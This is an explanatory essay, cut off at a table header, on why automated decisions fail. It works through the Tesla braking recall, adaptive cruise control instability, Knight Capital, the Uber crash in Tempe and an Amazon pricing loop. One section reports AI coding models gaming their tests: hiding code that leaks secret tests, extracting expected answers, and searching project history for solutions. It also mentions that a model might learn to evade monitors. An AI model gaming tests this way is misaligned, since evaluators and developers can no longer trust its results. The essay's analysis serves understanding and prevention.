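# Why automated decisions fail: bad design, emergent behaviour and adversarial inputs

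## What counts as a failed decision, and the three kinds of cause

An automated decision is a choice that a computer program makes and carries out with little or no human review. Programs now decide how hard a car should brake, which shares a fund should buy and whether a welfare claimant owes money. Some follow rules that a programmer wrote, others follow patterns extracted from data, and both sometimes produce results that neither their makers nor their users wanted. The causes fall roughly into three groups: a flaw in the program's own design, an unplanned interaction with other programs, and an input chosen to make the program fail.

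A single accident can illustrate all three kinds of cause. A self-driving car on a motorway brakes hard, and the car behind runs into it. In the first version, the timing bug, the car's code pairs a radar reading with a camera image from a fraction of a second earlier, and from the mismatch it computes that the vehicle in front has almost stopped. In the second, the braking wave, the code contains no mistake. The lane is full of cars from two manufacturers, each with its own rule for following the vehicle ahead. Each rule works well on its own, but in this traffic every car responds to a slowdown with a slightly larger one, so a touch on the brakes far up the road grows into an emergency stop. In the third, the altered sign, somebody has stuck a printed pattern on a roadside sign, and the car's camera software misreads it as an order to stop.

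The harm in the example is realistic. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares US federal reports on driverless cars with a national sample of police-reported crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes of 2021 to 2024 (those with an injury above the slightest grade, a tow or an airbag deployment), driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. This does not prove that driverless cars brake when they should not, since an inattentive driver can also hit a car that stops correctly. Jang considers abrupt braking as a possible explanation and finds no sign of it, because the driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact less often than the human-driven ones (52% against 65%). This check is rather indirect, since a car can brake abruptly and still be moving when it is hit.

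### Fault, error and failure

Reliability engineers describe accidents like this one as a chain from fault to error to failure, an account that comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong number in memory. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, a wording that allows for the fact that investigators usually have to infer the cause afterwards. A fault is active while it produces an error and otherwise dormant, which it can remain for years.

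A real case similar to the timing bug shows each link. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the fault was a break in communication between two onboard chips, caused by an update that Tesla sent to cars on 23 October 2021. It lay dormant until a car woke from a standby mode in which one of the chips had been asleep. The neural networks that process video on that chip then ran less consistently than they should and could assign negative velocities to other vehicles, which was the error. The failure occurred when the car acted on those values and needlessly sounded a collision warning or applied the emergency brakes. The recall covered 11,704 cars. Tesla said the risk was that a following vehicle could hit the car from behind. It knew of no crashes or injuries, and began sending out a corrected version on 25 October.

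Not every error causes a failure. The program may overwrite a wrong value before using it, or a redundant component may compensate for it. The chain can also continue past a failure, because one system's failure can be an external fault for the next. If a car brakes needlessly, its failure is an external fault for the program controlling the car behind.

Other authors use the word "error" differently. Programmers often mean the human mistake that put a flaw into the code, and engineers sometimes mean the gap between a computed value and the true one. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) defines an error as a static condition that may lead to a failure, which is close to the usage above. But it also discusses the cost of fixing an error at each stage of development, where Avižienis and colleagues would write "fault". It is safest to use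 "fault" for the cause, "failure" for the event, and "error" only for the wrong internal state between them.

Engineers call the statement of what a system should do its specification. A system can fail by departing from its specification, as the Tesla cars did, or by meeting a specification that was wrong. Suppose a manufacturer's specification requires full braking for any object in the lane. A plastic bag blows across the motorway and the car stops dead, as specified. Avižienis and colleagues call the flaw in such a case a specification fault, and note that people may recognise the event as a failure only from its consequences.

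They also concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable". For example, Scott and Yampolskiy count Chinese software that blocks mention of the Tiananmen Square massacre as a failure. They acknowledge that the software does exactly what it was intended to do, but they call it a failure because many outside observers see social harm in it. Its operators would presumably disagree. Any definition of failure that covers the plastic bag must include harm a system does while following its instructions, so it will leave some disputes of this kind open.

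Specifications are harder to pin down for a trained model, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical settings that a computer has adjusted on examples, rather than from rules that a person wrote. The computer adjusts these settings according to a training objective, a score for the model's performance such as the share of road signs it labels correctly. This objective is often the closest thing to a specification that exists, and it may match the designers' intentions poorly. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) describe learning programs that reach impossibly high scores by exploiting loopholes in their environment, and write that such a program "is simply doing what was specified, and incredibly well".

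### Bad design, emergent failure and adversarial input

Bad design is a fault inside one system, whether a coding mistake, a wrong specification, faulty training, or deployment in conditions the system cannot handle. The test is whether the system would have failed alone on ordinary inputs, meaning without any other program's reactions and on inputs that nobody picked to cause trouble. The timing bug meets this test, because a car on a test track behind a van with a steady human driver would sooner or later brake for nothing. Tesla's engineers did something similar when they reproduced the false braking at will on the day the first complaints came in. The plastic bag case also belongs in this category, although the code did what the specification required.

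An emergent failure comes from the interaction of several programs that each meet their own specification. The test is whether the failure needed the other programs. The braking wave did, and the mathematics of car-following explains how such a failure can happen. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reviews research on adaptive cruise control, the widely sold feature that keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, and distinguishes two kinds of stability. A cruise control is locally stable if the car returns to its proper speed and gap after a small disturbance when the car in front keeps a constant speed. It is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass down a line of cars.

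Near steady driving, three numbers describe how such a controller sets the car's acceleration: *a* is the response to a wider gap, *b* the response to the car's own speed, and *c* the response to the speed of the car in front. Local stability requires only *a* > 0 and *b* < 0, so that the car speeds up when the gap widens and eases off when it is going too fast. String stability also requires *b*² − *c*² ≥ 2*a*. In the simplest model that Korbmacher and colleagues treat, the controller aims for a gap of *T* seconds and corrects its speed over a relaxation time of *τ* seconds, so *a* = 1/(*Tτ*), *b* = −1/*τ* and *c* = 0. Any positive *T* and *τ* then give local stability, but string stability requires *T* to be at least twice *τ*. If the relaxation time is one second and the gap is 1.5 seconds, well within the 0.8 to 2.2 second range that the review cites from the international standard, each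 car passes a test on its own, but a line of these cars amplifies each slowdown.

Road experiments are consistent with the theory. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, fitted a model of this general type, with a sensor delay added, to more than 1,200 miles of driving in seven car models from two makes. By that fit, all seven were string unstable. The team then ran seven identical cars in a line behind a leader that slowed by 6 mph. The drop in speed grew to 25 mph by the last car, whose cruise control switched itself off. (Korbmacher and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same run from a later publication, give 19 mph.) The cars were identical, so the "other programs" in an emergent failure need not come from another manufacturer. The review also reports clear signs of string instability in a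 Swedish test of five cars from four manufacturers.

The example goes further than these experiments, in which Gunter and colleagues recorded a car handing control back to its driver but no collision. String stability would not guarantee safety. *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (2026) warns that a line of cars may damp small changes of speed and still become unsafe in hard braking.

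Whether a failure counts as bad design also depends on what the specification requires. According to the review, researchers who tested ten more cars in Hungary proposed string stability requirements for manufacturers. If regulators adopted such a rule, a car that amplified slowdowns would depart from its specification, and the same behaviour would count as bad design.

Financial markets are the other main setting for emergent failures, including the much-studied crash of 6 May 2010. Three trading terms help explain these failures. A market order is an instruction to buy or sell immediately at the best available price. Liquidity is the ease with which traders can buy or sell an asset without moving its price much. A high-frequency trader is a firm, or its program, that places and cancels large numbers of orders within fractions of a second. When liquidity is low, a large market order shifts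 the price, other firms' programs react to the new price, and their orders may shift it again. As on the motorway, each program's output becomes part of the next one's input.

An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen to make a system fail, and a failure is adversarial if it depended on that person. A car that misreads a sign because of a sticker designed to cause the misreading has failed adversarially, whereas if snow covers the sign, nobody chose the input and the fault lies in the design or the training. Avižienis and colleagues would call the sticker an attack, meaning a malicious external fault, and they add that an external fault can do harm only where the system already has a vulnerability. Adversarial failures therefore always involve design too, but they deserve their own category because the vulnerability might have stayed dormant as long as the car met only ordinary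 signs.

Attacks on road signs are possible, though less dependable than early laboratory results suggested. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four vehicle models from best-selling US brands, using stickers meant to stop the car from recognising stop signs and 25 mph signs. The stickers had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle, and worked every time in the other two. The car in the example has to see a command that is not there, which Wang and colleagues argue is at least as easy to achieve. Commercial systems commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it, so an attacker hiding a sign must succeed at every moment when the camera might detect it, while a false sign needs to be detected only once. The researchers list unexpected emergency braking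 among the possible results.

Software that reads text has similar weaknesses. A language model is trained to produce text, and a language-model agent is a program that lets such a model take a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending messages. Anyone who can add text to something the agent will read, such as a web page, can choose part of its input.

Deliberate attacks seem to make up a small share of reported failures. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in eight. Two of the eight involved programs pursuing hostile goals against opponents, with no human attacker in the usual sense. The count dates from 2021 and depends on what people chose to report, so it is weak evidence of how often attacks occur now.

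### What the classification is for

Scott and Yampolskiy hope that a systematic classification will "simplify the choice of response" to a failure. IEEE (2010), the engineers' professional body, gives similar reasons for its standard on classifying software anomalies, including analysing the causes of defects and catching defects earlier. In the example of the braking car, the right repair depends on the cause, even when the damage to the bumper is the same. A manufacturer can fix the timing bug by correcting its code, and Tesla had its correction in more than 99.8% of the affected cars within days. After a braking wave, it helps to change how the cars respond to one another, such as with longer gaps or radio links that tell each car what vehicles further ahead are doing, because no line of code is mistaken. If someone has altered a sign, the remedy is to clean it and make the recognition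 software harder to fool, though the software may need further work because an attacker can adapt to a new defence.

Knowing the kind of cause also helps in assigning responsibility. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that the parties behind a harmful system can include its owner, operator, manufacturer and designer. The kind of cause narrows down who might be responsible but doesn't settle it, and for some incidents the answer to more than one of the test questions is yes. For the timing bug, the first suspects are the people who wrote, tested and released the code. For the altered sign, someone outside the company is at fault, although the company may still have to explain why a sticker was enough to cause the failure. Responsibility for the braking wave is harder to assign, because each manufacturer can show that its own car did what its specification required.

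## Bad design: coding errors, wrong specifications and faulty training

The car with the timing bug and the car that stopped for a plastic bag both failed through bad design, but correcting the code would help only the first. The second did what its specification required, so its makers would have to change the specification. A trained model can also fail because its training rewarded something other than what the designers wanted. Engineers need to locate the fault before choosing a remedy, because a method that reliably finds coding errors can miss a wrong specification.

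Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, divide the failures of trained systems into omissions, where the designers left out something they should have provided, and commissions, where they did something they should not have. Omissions correspond roughly to design flaws and commissions to implementation flaws. Chanda and Banerjee warn that the two groups are "not airtight containers", because design and implementation depend on each other.

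### Code and deployment: Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for. This went on for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. These details come from the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a settlement between Knight and the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

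The program, an order router, received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until the parent was filled. An old function of the router, called Power Peg, relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence of steps and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The change broke Power Peg, so that if it were called again, it would send child orders without end.

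In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a programme for small investors' orders that the New York Stock Exchange would open on 1 August. The programmers meant the new code to replace Power Peg, and they reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that determines which piece of code handles an order. "Yes" called the new function on servers with the new code, but still called Power Peg on servers without it. Staff began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

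From about 8:01 a.m. on the morning of the failure, an internal system sent e-mails that mentioned the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight's staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg on them. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it did not pass this to the router. Staff looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so those servers also ran Power Peg on flagged orders, which made the problem worse. In all, Power Peg turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.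 Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it had sold without owning them.

In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to keep controls on the orders they send to exchanges.

In the vocabulary of fault, error and failure, the broken counter was a fault that stayed dormant for seven years, until the reused flag and the missed server activated it. The case meets the test for bad design because every piece belonged to one firm's router and the incoming orders were ordinary, though one can argue that it was also a failure of interaction between old code and new.

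### Testing, proof, staged release and outside limits

Two remedies for faults of this kind, testing and review, require few resources. Testers run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the specification. The SEC concluded that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. In a review, a second person reads the code or checks the installation. What the regulator called a "simple double-check" could have caught the missed server and averted the episode.

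A test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a precisely stated specification on every input the proof's assumptions allow. A simplified version of Knight's router shows how such a proof works. Suppose a parent order is for *Q* shares. Let *f* be the number of shares the exchanges have already traded for it, and *o* the number in child orders still waiting. The router should never commit to more shares than the customer wanted, so the specification is *f* + *o* ≤ *Q*.

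The proof must show that this inequality holds at the start and that no step of the program can break it. At the start, *f* and *o* are both zero. Sending a child order for *n* shares raises *o* by *n*, so the program must first check that *f* + *o* + *n* ≤ *Q*. When an exchange trades *k* shares, *o* falls by *k* and *f* rises by *k*, which leaves the sum unchanged. Cancelling a child order only lowers *o*. If the program has no other steps, the inequality holds for every order size and every sequence of trades, including sequences no tester would have tried. A version of the program with Power Peg's fault fails at the trading step, because *o* falls but *f* stays at zero, so the check keeps passing and the program keeps sending orders.

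The proof also assumes that the router receives a report of every trade, that the hardware works as its makers describe, and that the servers run the verified program. The last assumption was false at Knight, so even a correct proof about the new code would not have stopped the eighth server from running Power Peg. Verification also takes a lot of skilled work, so engineers mostly use it for small, critical programs.

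Staged release means installing a new version on a small part of a system, watching for trouble, and only then installing it everywhere. Knight installed its code in stages but gained nothing from it. The exchange's programme did not open until 1 August, so presumably no live order carried the flag in late July. A stage cannot reveal much if the new code has nothing to do. Staged release also depends on having a previous version that is safe to restore. Knight's previous version was more dangerous than the new one as long as flagged orders kept arriving, and the staff who restored it did not know that.

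A limit outside the program works even when nobody has diagnosed the fault. The unwanted trades collected in an internal account to which Knight had assigned a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. The final positions came to roughly $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. If the router had stopped automatically at the limit, Knight would have avoided most of the loss without knowing anything about Power Peg. The firm did have a price control that kept orders within 9.5% of the best quote, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. An outside limit does not fix the fault, and one that is too tight will halt legitimate business.

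### A wrong specification: the crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes the car's record of the last seconds before the crash. The driving system recorded no malfunction of its sensors or software.

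The system's radar detected the woman early enough, 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but the system wrongly predicted where she would go. It put each object it detected into a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other") and gave most classes a goal. The goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would normally be to continue along that lane. The system then predicted the object's path by combining this goal with the object's tracking history, the positions where it had already been detected.

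Uber's designers had made two choices that proved fatal in combination. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new. And the system had no goal of crossing the road for a pedestrian who was not near a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from the person's measured movement, but only if it went on classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never did so at all. For an object in the class "other" it assumed no movement. The following sequence comes from the NTSB:

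| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
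| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Someone walking steadily across a road is fairly easy to predict from a few successive positions. The system had four seconds of such positions but repeatedly discarded them. When it did keep a short history, as at 3.9 seconds, it combined it with the goal of a vehicle and predicted that she would travel along her lane, when she was walking across it. The unsteady classification was also a weakness, though the NTSB calls identifying objects a challenging task for any automated driving system. The designers had chosen to erase the history whenever the classification changed, and the program followed that rule correctly.

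The braking rules used up most of the remaining time. The designers defined an emergency as any situation that required the car to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared, or to change its deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the system detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. After that second, if braking within the two limits could still prevent a collision, the system braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

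The limits on braking may have mattered as much as the one-second delay. The car's rules capped its deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and let it change by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching full braking took 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds. Only 1.2 seconds were left before the impact, so the car could not have reached full braking even without the delay. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was stronger. In simulations by Volvo, it would have started 1.4 seconds before the impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, with an impact below 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed ideal sensors. Uber had switched the Volvo system off during automated driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands.

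Uber said it was concerned that, without the delay, false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. *AI Failures* (Banerjee and Chanda, 2020) uses the Tempe crash to illustrate this trade-off. A driverless car that brakes for every possible threat gives a jerky ride, while one that ignores most of them rides smoothly but may cause a serious accident. Uber also had some reason to worry about its cars being hit from behind. This had happened in 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in automated mode, although the NTSB does not link those collisions to needless braking.

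The NTSB named the operator, not the software, as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people who watch a reliable machine to stop paying attention. The crash can still be called a case of bad design, because Uber's specification gave the hardest task, responding to an emergency, to a person whose job for the rest of the trip was to watch. The NTSB notes that research consistently finds people are very poor at such monitoring.

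*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) divides engineering failures into flawed design, flawed implementation and missing safety features, and places the Uber crash in the last group. The silent handover to the operator and the disabled Volvo brakes fit that group. The discarded tracking history fits less well, because there the designers had added a harmful rule rather than left out a safeguard.

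Formal verification would not have saved the woman in Tempe. An engineer could in principle have proved that the software always withholds braking for one second in an emergency, and that it always starts a new history when an object's class changes. Both proofs would have been sound, but the car would have behaved the same way. Proving a more ambitious specification, such as "never hit a person whom the car could have avoided", requires assumptions about how people move. If one assumption is that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, the proof can succeed even though the car is still a danger to people who cross elsewhere. Testing has the same weakness when testers take the expected results from the specification. A trial on a closed road with a dummy pedestrian is better, because anyone watching can see that the outcome is wrong even if the car meets its specification.

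Uber's engineers therefore changed the rules. They made the system keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. They removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to soften an impact, and raised the limit on how quickly deceleration could change from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. They also found a way to keep Volvo's emergency braking active. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. This is encouraging but not surprising, since the engineers knew which accident they had to prevent. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms, but it had also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph.

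### Training on a stand-in

Knight's programmers and Uber's designers wrote rules that someone could read to find the bad one. Developers of a trained model instead choose a training objective, or reward, and often they cannot measure what they want. They cannot measure whether software is well made, for example, so they reward a stand-in such as passing a set of tests. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns the reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

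In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the computer makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely in future. Suppose that on a hard programming problem, honest attempts pass the tests 2% of the time, while attempts to find and copy the expected answers pass 90% of the time. A pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0. If the model tries copying in 1% of its attempts, its average reward is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.03. Copying earns more than this average and honest work earns slightly less, so training makes copying more common until it is the norm. If the problem is easy and honest attempts pass 95% of the time, training makes copying less common. Reward hacking should therefore occur mainly on hard problems where the model could reach the answers during training.

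A test of GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that OpenAI began to release in June 2026, shows how far the stand-in can drift from the goal. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the model's "time horizon". According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then calculates the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about the secret tests, and on another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

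METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours because too few of the long tasks remained. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The model was the same in all three calculations, so the more than twentyfold difference comes from how the attempts were counted. A developer who trains a model on passed tests also decides whether such attempts count as passes, usually without seeing how much that choice affects the result.

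METR does not say why the model cheats, and notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model does so. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post before publication, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI also acknowledges in its documentation that the model cheats on tasks.

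*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) provides more direct evidence about training. Gui gave leading coding models unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak, and nearly every model searched for it anyway. Some searched the project's recorded history for the official correction. Others inspected the underlying storage of that history, or searched the file system for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests. These attempts clustered on the hardest problems, as the arithmetic above would suggest. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. The fact that they kept searching where they could not succeed supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a capable model might also work out on the spot that a project's history is a good place to look, and Gui tested the models only after training.

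Reward hacking also varies with the task and the developer. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting it, found some in all three commercial coding agents it tested, and far more where the problem statement was ambiguous. So a vague specification and a faulty reward can make each other worse. The rate fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, which suggests that developers can reduce the behaviour even if they have not eliminated it.

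Knight could repair its router by deleting Power Peg, which was a particular stretch of code, but a language model's tendency to search the history for the answer can't be removed that way. The tendency is spread across a vast number of numerical settings that also produce the model's useful behaviour, and nobody knows how to edit just the ones responsible. Programmers can correct the ordinary code around the model, for instance by deleting the project's history before the model starts work. That closes one route, but Gui's models kept trying others after routes were closed.

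To change the tendency itself, developers have to change the reward or the training environment and train again. They can remove leaked answers, check solutions against tests the model has never had access to, or penalise attempts in which a monitor detects cheating. They must then retest the whole model, because further training can alter behaviour they didn't mean to change. A penalty for detected cheating is also another stand-in, because it applies only to the cheating that the monitor catches. METR approves of OpenAI's choice not to train against the model's written reasoning, arguing that such training would put pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. It adds that it might be more worried by a future model that showed far less misbehaviour, because that model could have learned to evade the monitors.

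Proof offers little help here. If training rewards copied answers, copying helps the model earn the highest possible reward, so a proof that it earns that reward would confirm that training had succeeded without exposing the fault. An outside limit on what the model can access is still useful because, as at Knight, it works even if nobody has found the fault.

### Is "bad design" only hindsight?

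Any fault looks obvious after an accident. An investigator who knows about the missed server can nearly always find a precaution that would have caught it. One could therefore object that "bad design" is just a name for whichever designs happened to fail. Banerjee and Chanda give this objection some support when they compare developers to the parties to a contract, who can never write down what should happen in every contingency. In their later paper, Chanda and Banerjee call it unrealistic to expect the developers of driverless vehicles to think of even most of the unusual situations on the road. Uber's records would not have pointed to the Tempe crash either. In the 37 earlier crashes and incidents, its test cars had hit a bollard and a parked car, but never a pedestrian.

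It is fairer to judge the designers by what they knew at the time, and Knight does badly by that standard. Other groups in the firm had written procedures for developing and installing code, and one trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. In October 2011 a desk mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. To see the need for safeguards, Knight only had to suppose that a router might malfunction, not foresee the problem with Power Peg, and the market access rule had required brokers to guard against erroneous orders since July 2011. The 97 e-mails are weaker evidence, because their importance is much easier to see now than it was among that morning's routine messages.

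Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained its operators for this hazard, but its software had no goal for pedestrians crossing there. The exact switches between the labels "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" would have been hard to predict, but a designer who accepts that the system will sometimes misclassify a person can ask in advance what the car should do when that happens.

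Whether a developer should have foreseen a trained model's failure depends on when they built it. By 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy had described programs that exploit loopholes in their environments, so a developer in 2026 can expect a model to look for loopholes but cannot list the ones it will find. A competent developer therefore searches for this behaviour before release and limits what the model can access. Chanda and Banerjee propose helping designers foresee more situations by having programs search traffic-camera footage for unusual incidents and turn them into test scenarios.

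The objection does succeed when "bad design" is used to mean that someone should have known better. A design can contain a fault that no competent person could have known about, and engineers would still have to fix the design. Whether someone should have known about the fault is a separate question, which matters for blame and for the law of design defects.

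## Emergent behaviour: how programs that work alone fail together

Knight could have prevented its loss by deleting Power Peg, and Uber's engineers improved their car by changing a few rules. An emergent failure, however, has no faulty program to fix. The braking wave was one example, but the price of a book is the easiest to follow in numbers.

### Two sellers and a book about flies

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, for sale on Amazon at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Used copies started at $35.54. According to *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011), a blog post that quotes him, both prices had risen by the next day, and he then checked them daily.

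Eisen, quoted in The Register (2011), worked out that each seller's program set its price from the other's. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival bordeebook, and some hours later bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Profnath presumably wanted to offer the cheapest new copy. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) repeats Eisen's suggestion that bordeebook charged more because it may not have owned the book. It had a good reputation, so it could ask 27% more and, if somebody ordered, buy the cheapest copy and send that.

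If bordeebook's price is *p*, profnath moves to 0.9983*p*, and bordeebook then moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983*p*, or about 1.2684*p*. Each round raises the price by nearly 27%. Eisen watched from 8 to 18 April, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), which leaves time for ten daily rounds. Ten rounds multiply the price by about 10.78 and take $2,198,177.95 to about $23.7 million. The peak on 18 April, as given in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), was $23,698,655.93. (Chiodo and Müller print profnath's multiplier as 0.9963. That would put the peak at only $23.2 million, so the figure Eisen reported fits the prices better.)

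The same arithmetic applies to any two sellers who price this way. If one sets its price at *a* times the other's, and the other sets its price at *b* times the first one's, each round multiplies both prices by *ab*. Prices grow without limit if *ab* is above 1, stay the same if it equals 1, and shrink towards zero if it is below 1. Because profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, any mark-up by bordeebook of more than about 0.17% would have made prices grow. If both sellers had undercut each other by profnath's margin, prices would have halved about every 204 rounds. The change depends on the number of rounds, not days, so two programs that repriced every second would raise prices as much in ten seconds as these two did in ten days.

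Neither rule produces strange prices on its own. Against a competitor who charges a steady $50, profnath's program would set its price at $49.92 and bordeebook's at $63.53, and both would stay there. The end of the episode confirms this. Profnath noticed the price and cut it, according to The Scholarly Kitchen. Chiodo and Müller add that one seller turned off its automatic pricing while the other did not, and that the remaining program soon returned to pricing the book at 1.270589 times the lowest price. Its rule had not changed, but the rival's price no longer responded to it.

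### What makes a failure emergent

A failure is emergent if every program involved met its own specification and the failure could not have happened with one program running alone. The first condition excludes bugs that spread from one program to the next, and the second excludes failures caused by a single wrong specification, such as the rule that made a car stop for a plastic bag.

Rushby's *On Emergent Misbehavior* expresses the idea in the notation of formal verification, where *A*‖*B* ⊢ *P* means that programs *A* and *B*, running together, guarantee property *P*. Even if engineers have proved that *A*‖*B* ⊢ *P* and *A*‖*C* ⊢ *Q*, and all three programs behave correctly, *A*‖*B*‖*C* may not guarantee *P*, because *C* can affect the interaction between *A* and *B* in a way nobody considered.

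Telephone systems, which Rushby lists among his examples, had many failures of this sort. A call-waiting service plays a tone when a second caller rings a busy line, and a forwarding service sends calls from a busy line to voicemail. Each service works with the exchange when it is the only one installed. If a subscriber has both, the forwarding service may send the second caller to voicemail before the tone can sound, so the subscriber is no longer guaranteed to hear about every call.

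Whether a failure counts as emergent depends on where one draws the line around a program. Chiodo and Müller treat Knight Capital as a case of a few algorithms inside one firm combining in an unintended way, but the first condition rules it out because Power Peg did not meet its own specification. The booksellers' case is less clear than it looks, since one can argue that any sensible pricing program should have a maximum price. If the sellers had included one in their specifications, a program that exceeded it would have been faulty. They apparently hadn't, and a maximum would have limited the price without removing the loop.

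Language model researchers use "emergent" in two other senses. An emergent capability is a skill that appears in larger models but not in smaller ones of the same kind. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Both concern a single model and its training, so a failure caused by either counts here as bad design, even if it was surprising.

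### Mogul's catalogue

The attempt to sort these failures into types goes back to Mogul's 2006 paper, *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*. Mogul argued that they would become more common as software grew more complex, connected and widely spread. He proposed one taxonomy for the kinds of misbehaviour and another for their usual causes, such as massive scale, decentralised control and unexpected loads. He also called for tools to anticipate, detect, diagnose and relieve these failures. The table gives six of his types, with a simple illustration of each.

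| Type | What happens | Illustration |
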